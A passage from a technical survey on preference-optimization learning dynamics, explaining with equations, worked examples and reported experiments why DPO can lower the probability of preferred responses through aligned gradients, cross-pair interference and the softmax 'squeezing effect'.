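| SimPO, IPO | Length of rejected response divided by length of preferred | Fell, on average per token |

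These results agree with the condition but test it only weakly, because an extra loss term that directly rewards the preferred response should raise its probability under almost any explanation of displacement.

The condition also suggests a choice of weights that works for every pair. If the ratio $w^+/w^-$ equals $\lVert g^-\rVert/\lVert g^+\rVert$, the update becomes

$$\frac{g^+}{\lVert g^+\rVert} - \frac{g^-}{\lVert g^-\rVert}.$$

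The preferred response then changes in proportion to $\lVert g^+\rVert(1-\cos)$ and the rejected one in proportion to $-\lVert g^-\rVert(1-\cos)$. To first order, the preferred one cannot fall and the rejected one cannot rise. When the gradients are almost parallel, however, neither response moves much, so the model learns little from the pair. Yuan and colleagues proposed this reweighting but did not test it.

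RC-DPO comes close to it, yet over 80% of preferred responses still lost probability in Cai and colleagues' best run. If the condition for a single pair were the whole explanation and RC-DPO had equalised the full gradients, no preferred response should have lost probability. Either the lengths measured on the output layer don't reliably reflect the full gradients, or something outside the condition also lowers the probability of preferred responses.

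Mouiche and Bahi reduced the weight of the rejected response only where it was already unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected log-ratio in the loss by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. In one version, the gate depends on the geometric mean of the rejected tokens' probabilities. The gate is 0.5 when that mean is 0.10, which gives a ratio $w^+/w^-$ of 2, and about 0.08 when the mean is 0.05, which gives a ratio of 13. On Pythia-410M, the preferred responses rose by 1.2 with the gate instead of falling by 11.9, but the margin grew by only 8.48 instead of 14.45.

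The general condition predicts the direction of this change. But the gate also makes the margin inside the loss smaller, so the coefficient $c$ shrinks more slowly and the preferred response receives a strong push for longer. The result combines both effects. How far the weight drops also seems to matter, since DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term on the same schedule for all pairs, still left the preferred responses 10.6 lower.

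### Why the two gradients align

The responses in a pair answer the same prompt and often share many words. To examine the effect of shared words, Yuan and colleagues considered two responses that differ in one token and are otherwise identical. Before that token, the contexts and targets are the same, so the two gradients cancel. At the differing token, the update favors the preferred response, but the tokens after it can lose probability.

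For example, a shared token might have probability 0.9 after the preferred token and 0.7 after the rejected one, with a single rival token in both cases. The preferred response raises the shared token's logit by 0.1, and the rejected response lowers it by 0.3. If both changes apply to the same logits, the net change is −0.2 for the shared token and +0.2 for its rival. The log-probability of the shared token in the preferred response then falls by 0.04 in units of $\eta c$.

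At the differing token, the gain in the same units is $1 - p^+ + p^-$, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of the two differing tokens. If these are 0.9 and 0.05, the gain is 0.15, so four shared tokens with a loss of 0.04 each outweigh it, and a longer shared ending lowers the preferred response's probability further.

This calculation assumes that the shared tokens are more likely after the preferred token than after the rejected one, an assumption Yuan and colleagues took from earlier work by Pal and colleagues. It also assumes that the update from one context carries over fully to the other, although the two contexts differ by a token.

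They tested the idea on the small version of GPT-2, which they first finetuned and then trained with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response gave the correct label and the rejected response the opposite one. Only the wording differed between datasets:

| Preferred response | Cosine of the two gradients | Log-probability of preferred |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive." | Soon negative | Rose |
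| "Positive sentiment." | Positive | Fell |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | More strongly positive | Fell further |

For one pair, they also compared the gradients of individual tokens. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those of tokens that appeared in both responses had high cosine similarities, close to 1 in some cases. The gradients of the whole responses therefore aligned because of the tokens they shared.

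The experiment supports the claim that greater alignment goes with a larger fall, but it does not confirm the condition's threshold. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that in both runs where the preferred response's probability fell, the inner product stayed below $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, so the condition predicted a rise. They suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose. Another possible cause is influence between pairs, since the preferred response to one tweet was the rejected response to another.

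### Three factors in a change of prediction

The inner product is a single number for two whole responses. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, broke such effects down further. They asked how a training step on one example changes the model's prediction in any other context. Let $x_u$ be the context of the training example, $y_u$ its target token, and $x_o$ a context in which we observe the model. For a step that raises the log-probability of $y_u$, the changes in the log-probabilities of all tokens in the observed context are

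$$\delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = \eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, r(x_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

The residual $r(x_u) = e_{y_u} - p(x_u)$ gives the push on the logits in the training context. The kernel $K(x_o, x_u)$ converts this push into changes of the logits in the observed context. It is a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and it is computed from the gradients of the logits:

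$$K(x_o, x_u) = J(x_o)\,J(x_u)^\top,$$

where $J(x)$ holds the gradient of each logit with respect to the parameters. If the logits in two contexts depend on the parameters in similar ways, the kernel has large entries and learning in one context strongly affects the other. Researchers call it the empirical neural tangent kernel.

The matrix $A(x_o)$ accounts for the softmax by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from the change in each logit. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their logits change by 2, 1 and 0. The weighted average is 1.6, so the log-probabilities change by about 0.4, −0.6 and −1.6. The second token loses probability even though its logit rises.

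Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares the residual to a force and the other two factors to what determines how that force acts on the observed prediction. For example, when a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits learns that an image shows a 4, it also gives "4" a higher probability for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike and the kernel between them is large.

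A DPO step contains two such forces. For single-token responses the change is

$$\delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx \eta c\, A(x_o)\,\big[K(x_o, x^+)\,r^+ - K(x_o, x^-)\,r^-\big].$$

Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the residuals of the preferred and rejected tokens, and $x^+$ and $x^-$ are their contexts. Longer responses contribute a sum over their tokens. The observed context can belong to either response in the pair or to a response absent from the data, so the formula covers responses that the inner product condition does not.

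It also contains that condition as a special case. Each token's gradient is its residual multiplied by the gradients of the logits, so

$$g^+\!\cdot g^- = \sum_{k,l} (r^+_k)^\top K(x^+_k, x^-_l)\, r^-_l,$$

where $k$ runs over the tokens of the preferred response and $l$ over those of the rejected one. A combination of two tokens contributes most when the model found both of them unlikely and their contexts are closely linked. If the same token is the target in two similar contexts, the residuals point in similar directions and the contribution is usually positive. This matches the high cosines that Yuan and colleagues found for shared words.

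For single-token responses the contexts are identical, and the change in the preferred token becomes

$$\delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta c\,(e_{y^+} - p)^\top K(x,x)\,(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}).$$

If training adjusts only the unembeddings and leaves the hidden embedding $h$ fixed, $K(x,x)$ is $\lVert h\rVert^2$ times the identity matrix. The change is then $\eta c\,\lVert h\rVert^2(1 - p^+ + p^-)$, which is positive as long as the rejected token has nonzero probability. Yuan and colleagues proved this for a model that spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens.

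In Razin and colleagues' experiment, however, the preferred "Yes" became less likely. The kernel must therefore have linked different tokens, so that pushing "Yes" up and "No" down raised the logits of other tokens even more. The CHES score approximates the difference $g^+\!\cdot g^- - \lVert g^+\rVert^2$ by using hidden embeddings instead of gradients.

### Is the kernel stable?

The decomposition holds for only one step, because the kernel changes as the parameters change. To draw conclusions about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable. This assumption is weaker than that of a constant kernel, which is realistic only for very wide networks trained with very small steps.

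They checked the assumption directly on the handwritten-digit network, using 20 images of each digit. The size of the kernel changed a great deal during training, but after a disorderly phase of about 30 passes through the data, the order of influence stayed fairly stable, and digits that strongly affected each other continued to do so.

Calculating the kernel for a language model requires too much computation, so researchers tracked a lower bound on its size, along with the average change in log-probability, whose sign shows the direction of the influence. Both were relatively stable during SFT and DPO. But the condition for displacement compares two quantities that may be close to each other, so a small shift in either can reverse the result. Rough stability of the kernel is therefore much better evidence about which responses influence each other most than about whether a particular preferred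 response will become more or less likely over a full run.

### Larger steps and adaptive optimizers

A token's log-probability is a concave function of the logits, so for any given change in the logits, the first-order estimate of the new log-probability is either exact or too high. A preferred response that is predicted to rise slightly can therefore fall if the step is large enough. This fits the suspicion of Yuan and colleagues about their sentiment runs, although the logits are also a nonlinear function of the parameters, and the resulting error can go in either direction.

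Most developers train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which gives each parameter its own step size. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, represent this by a matrix $P$ with positive entries on the diagonal. The margin of a pair still grows when the model takes a small step on that pair alone. For the preferred response, however, the relevant quantity becomes

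$$(g^+)^\top P\, g^+ - (g^+)^\top P\, g^-.$$

An update that raises the preferred response's log-probability under plain gradient descent can lower it under Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients for the preferred and dispreferred responses are $g^+ = (1, 2)$ and $g^- = (2, 1)$, which have equal lengths. With plain gradient descent, the preferred response's log-probability rises by $5 - 4 = 1$, in units of the step size. If the optimizer makes the steps for the second parameter ten times smaller, it changes by $1.4 - 2.2 = -0.8$. The guarantee for gradients of equal length does not carry over to Adam. To restore it, normalising the gradients would have to take the optimizer's step sizes into account.

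### The influence of other pairs

Each preference pair contributes to only a few steps of a training run. With 5,000 pairs and batches of four, one pass through the data takes 1,250 steps, and each pair is used in one of them. During the other 1,249 steps, the log-probabilities of its responses change only because gradients from other pairs update the same parameters.

Xu and colleagues wrote down the combined effect for training in very small steps on all $N$ pairs at once. Let $v_i = g_i^+ - g_i^-$ be the gradient of the margin of pair $i$, and $c_i$ its coefficient. The margin of pair $j$ then changes at the rate

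$$\frac{d\Delta_j}{dt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\; v_j\!\cdot v_i.$$

The same reasoning gives the rate for the preferred response of pair $j$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y_j^+ \mid x_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\; g_j^+\!\cdot\big(g_i^+ - g_i^-\big).$$

The term with $i = j$ is the change that the inner product condition describes. The other terms can have either sign, so the probability of a preferred response can fall even if its own pair satisfies the condition for a rise. With several pairs, some margins may also fail to grow.

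Pairs that the model has not yet learned to separate dominate these sums, because $c_i$ shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair $i$ with a margin of zero has about 75 times the coefficient of a pair $j$ with a margin of 50. If $v_j\!\cdot v_i$ is negative, pair $i$ alone can reverse the progress of pair $j$, even when the inner product is only a fiftieth the size of $\lVert v_j\rVert^2$.

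To see how often margins fell, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 11,600 problems from the MATH dataset and followed 50 training examples. They varied the weight of the rejected response from 0 to 1, where 1 is standard DPO, and counted the examples whose margin rose above 100 and later dropped below it again:

| Weight of rejected response | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
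| Margins that fell back | 1 | 47 | 9 | 42 | 4 |

Margins did fall back, and in standard DPO no small step on the pair itself can cause this, so the four cases in the last column suggest that other pairs interfered. The evidence is weaker at lower weights, because a step on a pair can then shrink that pair's own margin if its two gradients are closely aligned and differ in length. The counts also do not increase steadily with the weight of the rejected response, although in theory a higher weight should concentrate the gradient on hard pairs faster. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not fully explain the related ups and downs in accuracy. The experiment tracked only margins. Their closed-form theory treats the two responses as the only possible answers, so the preferred one must gain probability whenever the margin grows. They name $g^+\!\cdot g^- > \lVert g^+\rVert^2$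 as the point beyond which the margin may no longer track the preferred response's probability.

If the inner products between different pairs were independent and averaged zero, their effects would mostly cancel in a large dataset. Xu and colleagues use this assumption to analyze training as if each pair were isolated, but they call it strong and expect it to fail for similar prompts.

Ren gives evidence from SFT that influence between prompts does not average out. Training on many prompts raised the log-probability of each preferred response even when he measured it after a different prompt from the training set. This log-probability rose throughout training, though more slowly than with the correct prompt. The log-probability of preferred responses from the test set rose at first and then fell.

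In DPO, the preferred responses of other pairs raise a response's probability, and their rejected responses lower it. If most responses in a dataset resemble each other in style and vocabulary, both effects are large, and the outcome depends on the difference between them. When the gradients of rejected responses have larger norms than those of preferred responses across the dataset, training can lower the probability of the features that all the responses share.

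## The squeezing effect: what happens when an unlikely token is pushed down

The gradient inner product condition covers only the two responses in a pair. The softmax links the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, so we have to follow every token to see where the probability lost by those responses goes. Ren and Sutherland did this for a single negative step. They found that pushing down an already unlikely token raises the probability of the most likely token and lowers the probability of nearly all the others. They named this the squeezing effect.

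### A negative step on one token

Suppose that the hidden embedding $h$ of a context stays fixed and that training changes only the unembeddings. Ren and Sutherland made this simplification, which reduces the problem to ordinary logistic regression. A step on the log-probability of a target token $y$ then changes the logits by a multiple of the residual $e_y - p$. In DPO the multiple is $s = \eta c\lVert h\rVert^2$, so a higher learning rate or a longer hidden embedding makes the step larger. A negative step subtracts the residual:

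$$\Delta z_y = -s\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +s\,p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq y.$$

The target's logit falls, and every other logit rises by $s$ times its token's probability. The changes sum to zero, as Li points out in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025).

The likely tokens get the largest increases because of the softmax denominator, which sums the exponentiated logits over the vocabulary. A gradient step can lower the target's probability by lowering its logit or by enlarging this sum. Raising a logit by 0.1 enlarges the sum by about 7% if the token has probability 0.70, but by only about 0.1% if the token has probability 0.01. Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to its effect, so most of the increase goes to tokens that were already likely. Ren gives this explanation in his thesis.

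Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and $s = 1$. Pushing down the last token changes the logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. The new probabilities are about 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. The last token loses only 0.008, but the top token gains 0.10. Nearly all of this gain comes from the two middle tokens, which lose probability even though their logits rise, because the top token's logit rises more.

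The outcome depends on which token the step pushes down:

| Target | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Token 1 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Token 2 | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| Token 3 | 0.829 | 0.144 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Token 4 | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

When the target is the top token, every other token gains. With any other target, only the top token gains.

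A step of $s = 1$ is far larger than a normal training step, but the imbalance also appears with a small one. With $s = 0.01$, pushing down the last token lowers its probability by about 0.00015 and raises the top token's by about 0.0012, eight times as much.

### Which tokens gain

For small steps, a simple rule determines which tokens gain. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derived it for reinforcement learning, but it holds for any step on a token's log-probability. After a negative step on $y$, the probability of another token $v$ changes by

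$$\Delta p_v \approx s\,p_v\,(p_v + p_y - C), \qquad C = \sum_u p_u^2.$$

The number $C$ is the chance that two independent samples from the distribution are the same token. It is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability, and it equals $1/V$ when $V$ tokens are equally likely. A token gains if its probability and the target's add up to more than $C$.

In the example, $C$ is 0.538. If the last token is the target, another token gains only if its probability is above 0.528, which is true only of the top token. If the top token is the target, its probability of 0.70 exceeds $C$, so all the others gain.

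YSS and colleagues call a target a peak if its probability is at least $C$, and a valley if it is lower. Pushing down a peak raises the probability of every other token, while pushing down a valley raises only tokens with a probability above $C - p_y$. Whether a token counts as unlikely in the squeezing effect therefore depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. A token with probability 0.20 is a valley next to one with 0.70, but it would be a peak next to eight tokens with 0.10 each, where $C$ is 0.12.

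The same distinction determines whether the distribution becomes more or less concentrated. Entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, starts at 0.83 in the example. Pushing down the last token lowers it to 0.63, while pushing down the top token raises it to 0.96. YSS and colleagues showed more generally that, to first order, pushing down an unlikely token lowers entropy, while pushing down a likely one usually raises it.

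Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, distinguish the cases by the token's rank instead. They argue that pushing down the top token can flatten the distribution, while pushing down a lower-ranked one can squeeze probability towards the top. Rank is a good guide when one token dominates, but a less reliable one when two tokens have similarly high probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities 0.45 and 0.40 and many rare tokens share the rest, $C$ is about 0.36. Because 0.40 is above $C$, pushing down the second token raises the probability of every other token, as pushing down the first does.

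### What Ren and Sutherland proved

Two of Ren and Sutherland's results hold for any distribution and any step size: the target loses probability, and the most likely of the other tokens gains. The proof compares each token's probability before the step, $p_v$, with its probability afterwards, $p_v'$:

$$\frac{p_v'}{p_v} = \frac{1}{\sum_u p_u\, e^{\Delta z_u - \Delta z_v}}$$

The denominator is an average of exponentials, weighted by the old probabilities. For the target, every other logit has risen relative to the target's, so the average is above 1 and the target's probability falls. For the most likely other token, no logit has risen by more and the target's logit has fallen, so the average is below 1 and that token's probability rises.

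They describe the remaining results as trends that depend on the shape of the distribution. If all tokens are equally likely, the probability the target loses is split equally among the others. With four tokens at 0.25 and $s = 1$, the target falls to 0.109 and the others rise to 0.297 each. If the distribution is strongly peaked, every token except the top one falls. This follows from the small-step rule, because when one token has a probability of 0.9, $C$ is at least 0.81 and no other token can have more than 0.10.

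Between these extremes, Ren and Sutherland expected less likely tokens to fall even when the distribution is only slightly uneven, though they gave no guarantee. By the small-step rule, slight unevenness is usually not enough. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, pushing down the last token raises all three others, at $s = 1$ as well as for small steps. What always holds is a relative version of this trend. The odds between any two tokens other than the target change by a factor of

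$$e^{s(p_i - p_j)},$$

so the likelier one always gains on the other. In the first example, the odds of the 0.70 token against the 0.20 token grow from 3.5 to 5.8.

The last trend, according to Ren and Sutherland, is that a less likely target makes the other tokens fall further and the top token rise further. If we hold the distribution and the step size fixed, the other tokens do fall further, but the top token rises less. In the table above, it gains 0.177 when the target has probability 0.20 and only 0.103 when the target has probability 0.01. A likelier target has more probability to lose, which leaves more for every other token.

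As described, more of the top token's gain comes from tokens other than the target when the target is less likely. Their share is about 18% when the target has probability 0.20 and about 92% when it has probability 0.01. Pushing down an unlikely token is harmful mainly because nearly all of the top token's gain comes from these other tokens.

### Simulations

Ren and Sutherland also simulated single steps in a logistic regression with 50 classes, each standing for a token. They used random features and a learning rate of 0.5, and changed the starting distribution and the target:

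| Starting distribution | Target of the negative step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, about 0.02 per class | Class 42 | The other classes gained about equally |
| Peaked on classes 5 to 11 | Class 11, the most likely | Classes 6, 9 and 10 gained, and the rest hardly changed |
| Peaked on classes 5 to 11 | Class 42, about 0.00001 | Class 11 gained sharply, and all others fell |

In the last case, even classes 6, 9 and 10, which had been fairly likely before the step, lost probability. For comparison, a positive step on one class raised that class's probability and lowered all the others.

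The effect was stronger in a simulation with 1,000 classes. Ren and Sutherland infer that it matters in language models, which often have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. But the small-step rule depends only on the probabilities and the step size, not on the number of tokens. Ren and Sutherland suspect that the step was effectively larger in that simulation, because the effective step size depends on the length of the feature vector. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that a large vocabulary makes squeezing worse.

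These simulations cover single steps, but repeated steps on the same target reinforce each other, because each step makes the top token more likely and the next step raises its logit by more. In the four-token example, five steps of $s = 1$ pushing down the 0.01 token raise the top token's probability from 0.70 to 0.99 and reduce the second token's from 0.20 to 0.006. In DPO, the coefficient $c$ shrinks as the margin grows, which slows this process.

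Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, analyzed how the residual grows over repeated negative steps. To first order, each step multiplies each component of the residual by $1 + s\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Components in the directions of highest curvature therefore grow fastest.

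They tested this on an example with three classes. They first trained the model to predict class 0, as a stand-in for SFT, and then applied negative steps to class 1. Classes 1 and 2 lost probability, and class 0 gained it. A correction to counteract the growth along the most curved directions weakened the effect. Mouiche and Bahi also reproduced squeezing in a logistic regression, so it doesn't require a language model or the DPO loss.

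### Gradients on probability and on log-probability

DPO pushes down the log-probability of the rejected response. If a loss pushed down the probability itself, the steps on unlikely tokens would be much smaller, because the gradient of $p_y$ is $p_y$ times the gradient of $\log p_y$. Every other logit would rise by $s\,p_y\,p_v$ instead of $s\,p_v$. For the 0.01 token in the example, the logit changes would be a hundred times smaller, and the top token's probability would rise only from 0.700 to 0.701.

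A general formula in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) covers both cases. If a loss depends only on the probability of the target token, its gradient with respect to the logits is always a multiple of the residual. The paper derives this for SFT, where the loss raises the target, but the same calculation works for a loss that lowers it. Changing the loss therefore changes the size of the step but not its direction:

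| Quantity that training minimizes | Multiple of the residual | At $p_y = 0.70$ | At $p_y = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p_y$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $p_y$ | $p_y$ | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| $-\log(1-p_y)$ | $p_y/(1-p_y)$ | 2.33 | 0.01 |

The last row is the unlikelihood loss, another way to train a model away from a token. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the gradient of this loss with respect to the target token's logit. The gradient equals $p_y$, so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely, whereas the gradient of the log-probability does not.

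Some accounts of the squeezing effect use the gradient of the probability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026, *Anchored Policy Optimization*) and Peng and colleagues write that a negative step on token $y$ raises the logit of another token $v$ in proportion to $p_y\,p_v$. This formula ranks the other tokens correctly, since $p_y$ is the same for all of them. But it implies that squeezing disappears as $y$ becomes unlikely, which is when Ren and Sutherland consider it most serious.

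Both papers study reinforcement learning methods that divide a token's probability by its probability under an earlier copy of the model. If the current model is similar to that copy, the division cancels the factor $p_y$. Yang and colleagues' derivation for GRPO confirms this, because the push on the logit of every other token $v$ is proportional to $p_v$ alone.

### Why off-policy data makes squeezing worse

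In on-policy training, the factor $p_y$ returns because the model samples token $y$ with probability $p_y$. Training therefore rarely pushes down an unlikely token, although each push has full strength. If training applied the same negative step to every sampled token, the logit changes would average to zero. In the four-token example, the top token would be the target in 70% of steps, and each of these would lower its logit by 0.30. The other 30% of steps would each raise it by 0.70, which cancels the decrease on average.

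In practice the cancellation is only partial, because rejected responses are not a random sample of what the model writes. Still, on-policy data contains relatively few valleys. YSS and colleagues found far fewer valleys than peaks among the tokens that three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters sampled on mathematics problems.

Off-policy data removes this protection. DPO pushes the rejected tokens down on every pass through the data, however unlikely they are. The coefficient $c$ does not correct for this, because it depends on the margin, which starts at zero for every pair. Ren and Sutherland use this difference between on-policy and off-policy data to explain why on-policy versions of DPO often work better.

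Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest how often off-policy text differs from a model's most likely tokens. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the reference solutions to 1,000 MATH problems and checked how highly the model ranked each next token. About 16% of the tokens were not ranked first, and 2.5% were not in the top eight. At these rates, a 200-token solution would contain about 32 tokens that were not ranked first, including about 5 outside the top eight. These solutions were correct, so the shares for rejected responses could be different.

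Rejected on-policy responses can also become unlikely if developers collect them once and then train on them for a long time. Each step lowers the probability of the rejected tokens, so later steps push down tokens that are already less likely.

Squeezing often does not raise the probability of the preferred response either. If that response is also off-policy, many of its tokens are not the model's most likely ones, and the added probability goes to tokens that appear in neither response. Ren and Sutherland note that the most likely tokens reflect what the model learned before DPO and need not form a good answer.

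### Pairs in the same context

The analysis so far covers a negative step alone, but DPO combines each negative step with a positive one. If the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same context, the squeezing effect disappears, because the distribution $p$ cancels and only the logits of these two tokens move, by $+s$ and $-s$. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this limit and also credit the point to Razin and colleagues.

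Suppose that the 0.20 token in the example is preferred and the 0.01 token is rejected. With $s = 1$, the four probabilities become about 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.003. The preferred token's probability doubles. The top token's probability falls by 0.18, whereas the negative step alone raised it by 0.10. The probabilities of the tokens outside the pair shrink by the same factor, so the odds between them do not change.

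Even here, the negative step reduces the preferred token's gain, though it cannot turn that gain into a loss. A positive step alone would raise the token's probability to 0.50, because it would also lower the top token's logit by 0.70. The negative step raises the top token's logit by the same amount, canceling that reduction.

This holds only while the hidden embedding stays fixed. The drop in the probability of "Yes" in Razin and colleagues' single-token experiment must therefore come from changes to the hidden embedding, not from squeezing at the softmax.

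### After the responses diverge

The positive and negative steps stop cancelling once the two responses diverge. Ren gives the example of a preferred response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". The negative step lowers the probability of "believe" after "I don't", and no positive step in that context offsets it. If "believe" is already unlikely there, the negative step squeezes probability towards the most likely next word.

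This squeezing affects the preferred response only if the update carries over to its contexts. When training changes only the unembeddings, the logits in a preferred context change by

$$\Delta z = s\,(r^+ - \kappa\, r^-), \qquad \kappa = \frac{h^+\!\cdot h^-}{\lVert h^+\rVert^2},$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden embeddings of the two contexts, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the residuals of the preferred and rejected tokens, and $s$ is $\eta c\lVert h^+\rVert^2$. If the contexts have the same embedding, $\kappa$ is 1 and the cancellation is back. If the embeddings are perpendicular, $\kappa$ is 0 and the rejected token has no effect on the preferred context.

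A rough calculation shows how much squeezing it takes to lower a preferred token's probability. Suppose both contexts have the distribution from the example, with probability 0.20 for the preferred token and 0.01 for the rejected one. For a small step, the push on the preferred token raises its log-probability by $1.14s$, and the push against the rejected token lowers it by $0.33\kappa s$. A single rejected token therefore cannot outweigh the push on the preferred token, even at $\kappa = 1$. To cancel that push, the values of $\kappa$ for all the rejected tokens that affect this context would have to add up to about 3.5.

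That is possible in a full training run, because a response has many tokens and a dataset has many pairs. Ren attributes the drop in the probability of preferred responses to this accumulation across pairs. The result also depends on which token is preferred. If the preferred token in this calculation were the one with probability 0.70, pushing down the rejected token would raise the preferred token's probability.

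Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs when positive and negative steps come in pairs. His small model had a 16-token vocabulary, predicted each token from the one before it, and used a fixed random embedding for each context. The preferred and rejected sequences were random tokens of equal length. The predicted distributions became flatter with positive steps alone, but more peaked with positive and negative steps of equal size. Ren takes this as confirmation that squeezing accumulates over long sequences.

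The experiment shows that paired steps can concentrate a distribution, but squeezing may not be the cause. Both sequences came from the same uniform distribution, so the positive and negative steps favored no token on average. Chance differences between the sequences would still raise some logits and lower others, which alone makes distributions more peaked. Testing pairs whose tokens always follow the same context would separate the two explanations, because squeezing would then cancel while the chance differences remained.

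## Evidence for the squeezing effect in language models

If squeezing occurs in language models, DPO should raise the probability of the tokens that were already most likely and lower that of nearly all other text, including text that appears in no preference pair. Testing this requires measuring more than the two responses in a pair, so Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of response to the same prompts during training. Later studies changed the training in ways that should weaken squeezing and tested whether the preferred response kept its probability.

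### Probing many responses to the same prompt

Ren and Sutherland trained four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each run used 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts they prepared extra responses, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred and rejected responses, preferred responses to other prompts, unrelated English sentences, and the words of the preferred response in random order. Every 25 updates, they recorded the average log-probability of each kind. They did the same during SFT on the preferred responses, for comparison:

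| Response | During SFT | During DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Rose throughout | Fell after the first updates |
| Rephrasings of the preferred | Rose slightly, then fell | Fell faster than the preferred |
| Rejected | Rose slightly, then fell | Fell faster than its own rephrasings |
| Preferred response to another training prompt | Rose slowly | Fell |
| Scrambled words | Fell throughout | Fell |

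Rephrasings of the preferred response also lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one. We would expect this order from the kernel, because training on a response partly carries over to its rephrasings. But Ren and Sutherland doubted that the effect of training against the rejected response could carry over strongly enough to lower the probability of everything else so fast, so they looked for the tokens that gained probability.

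They fed each preferred response to the model and took the token with the highest probability at every position. The summed log-probability of these greedy tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For a response of 100 tokens, that would raise the typical probability of the top token from about 0.32 to 0.53. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses by less, from −130 to −90.

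Scoring a fixed text in this way is called teacher forcing. It makes checkpoints easy to compare, but the greedy tokens do not form a text the model would generate, because each one is predicted from the preceding words of the preferred response rather than from the earlier greedy tokens. The rise in their probability shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated along the preferred response. Some of that concentration may come from the positive half of DPO, since many tokens in the preferred response are also the greedy tokens. The better evidence for squeezing is that the greedy tokens gained probability while the preferred response lost it, which did not happen during SFT.

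### Which tokens lose the probability

The gap in log-probability between the greedy tokens and the preferred response can grow only at positions where the two differ. In Mouiche and Bahi's run on Pythia-410M, the log-probability gap between the most likely output and the preferred responses grew by 17.75. If they scored that output as Ren and Sutherland did, all of this growth came from positions where another token ended up more likely than the preferred one.

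*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* examines how the log-probabilities of individual tokens changed when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Most changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop within a response was typically around 10. The paper concludes that a few outlier tokens cause much of the displacement.

Hundreds of small falls can add up to more than 10, so comparing the worst token with the typical one does not show how much of the total fall comes from outliers. The paper's remedy, which penalizes changes in the pair's total probability, provides stronger evidence. With this penalty, the largest falls shrank, the other tokens changed about as much as before, and the preferred responses kept roughly their original probability.

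Squeezing would produce such outliers, because a preferred token that is not the model's most likely token can lose probability with every step, while the most likely tokens gain. The paper itself gives another possible cause, the large gradients of unlikely tokens.

### More SFT before DPO

Ren and Sutherland also ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, with the same learning rate throughout. The longer the SFT, the faster the probabilities of all the responses fell during DPO. They attribute this to squeezing, because long SFT makes predictions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, so DPO pushes down tokens that already have little probability.

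Squeezing and the gradient inner product condition could each explain this result for the preferred response. SFT shrinks the residuals of preferred tokens, which also makes a fall in their probability more likely, and part of the fall may only reverse the gain from SFT. The probability of unrelated and scrambled text fell faster, which fits squeezing better because SFT had not trained the model on that text.

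### Training on the rejected responses first

A more direct test is to make the rejected responses likely before DPO lowers their probability. Ren and Sutherland did this by adding them to the SFT data, a method they call "extend". They trained Qwen1.5-1.8B for two epochs on both responses from 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs, then ran DPO as usual. For the baseline, SFT used only the preferred responses.

The greedy tokens became less likely at the start of DPO and ended below their level in the baseline. This agrees with the small-step rule, under which pushing down a likely token spreads probability out. All the other responses, including the preferred ones, fell more slowly than in the baseline. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku then compared the two models' answers to about 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the model with extended SFT won:

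| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
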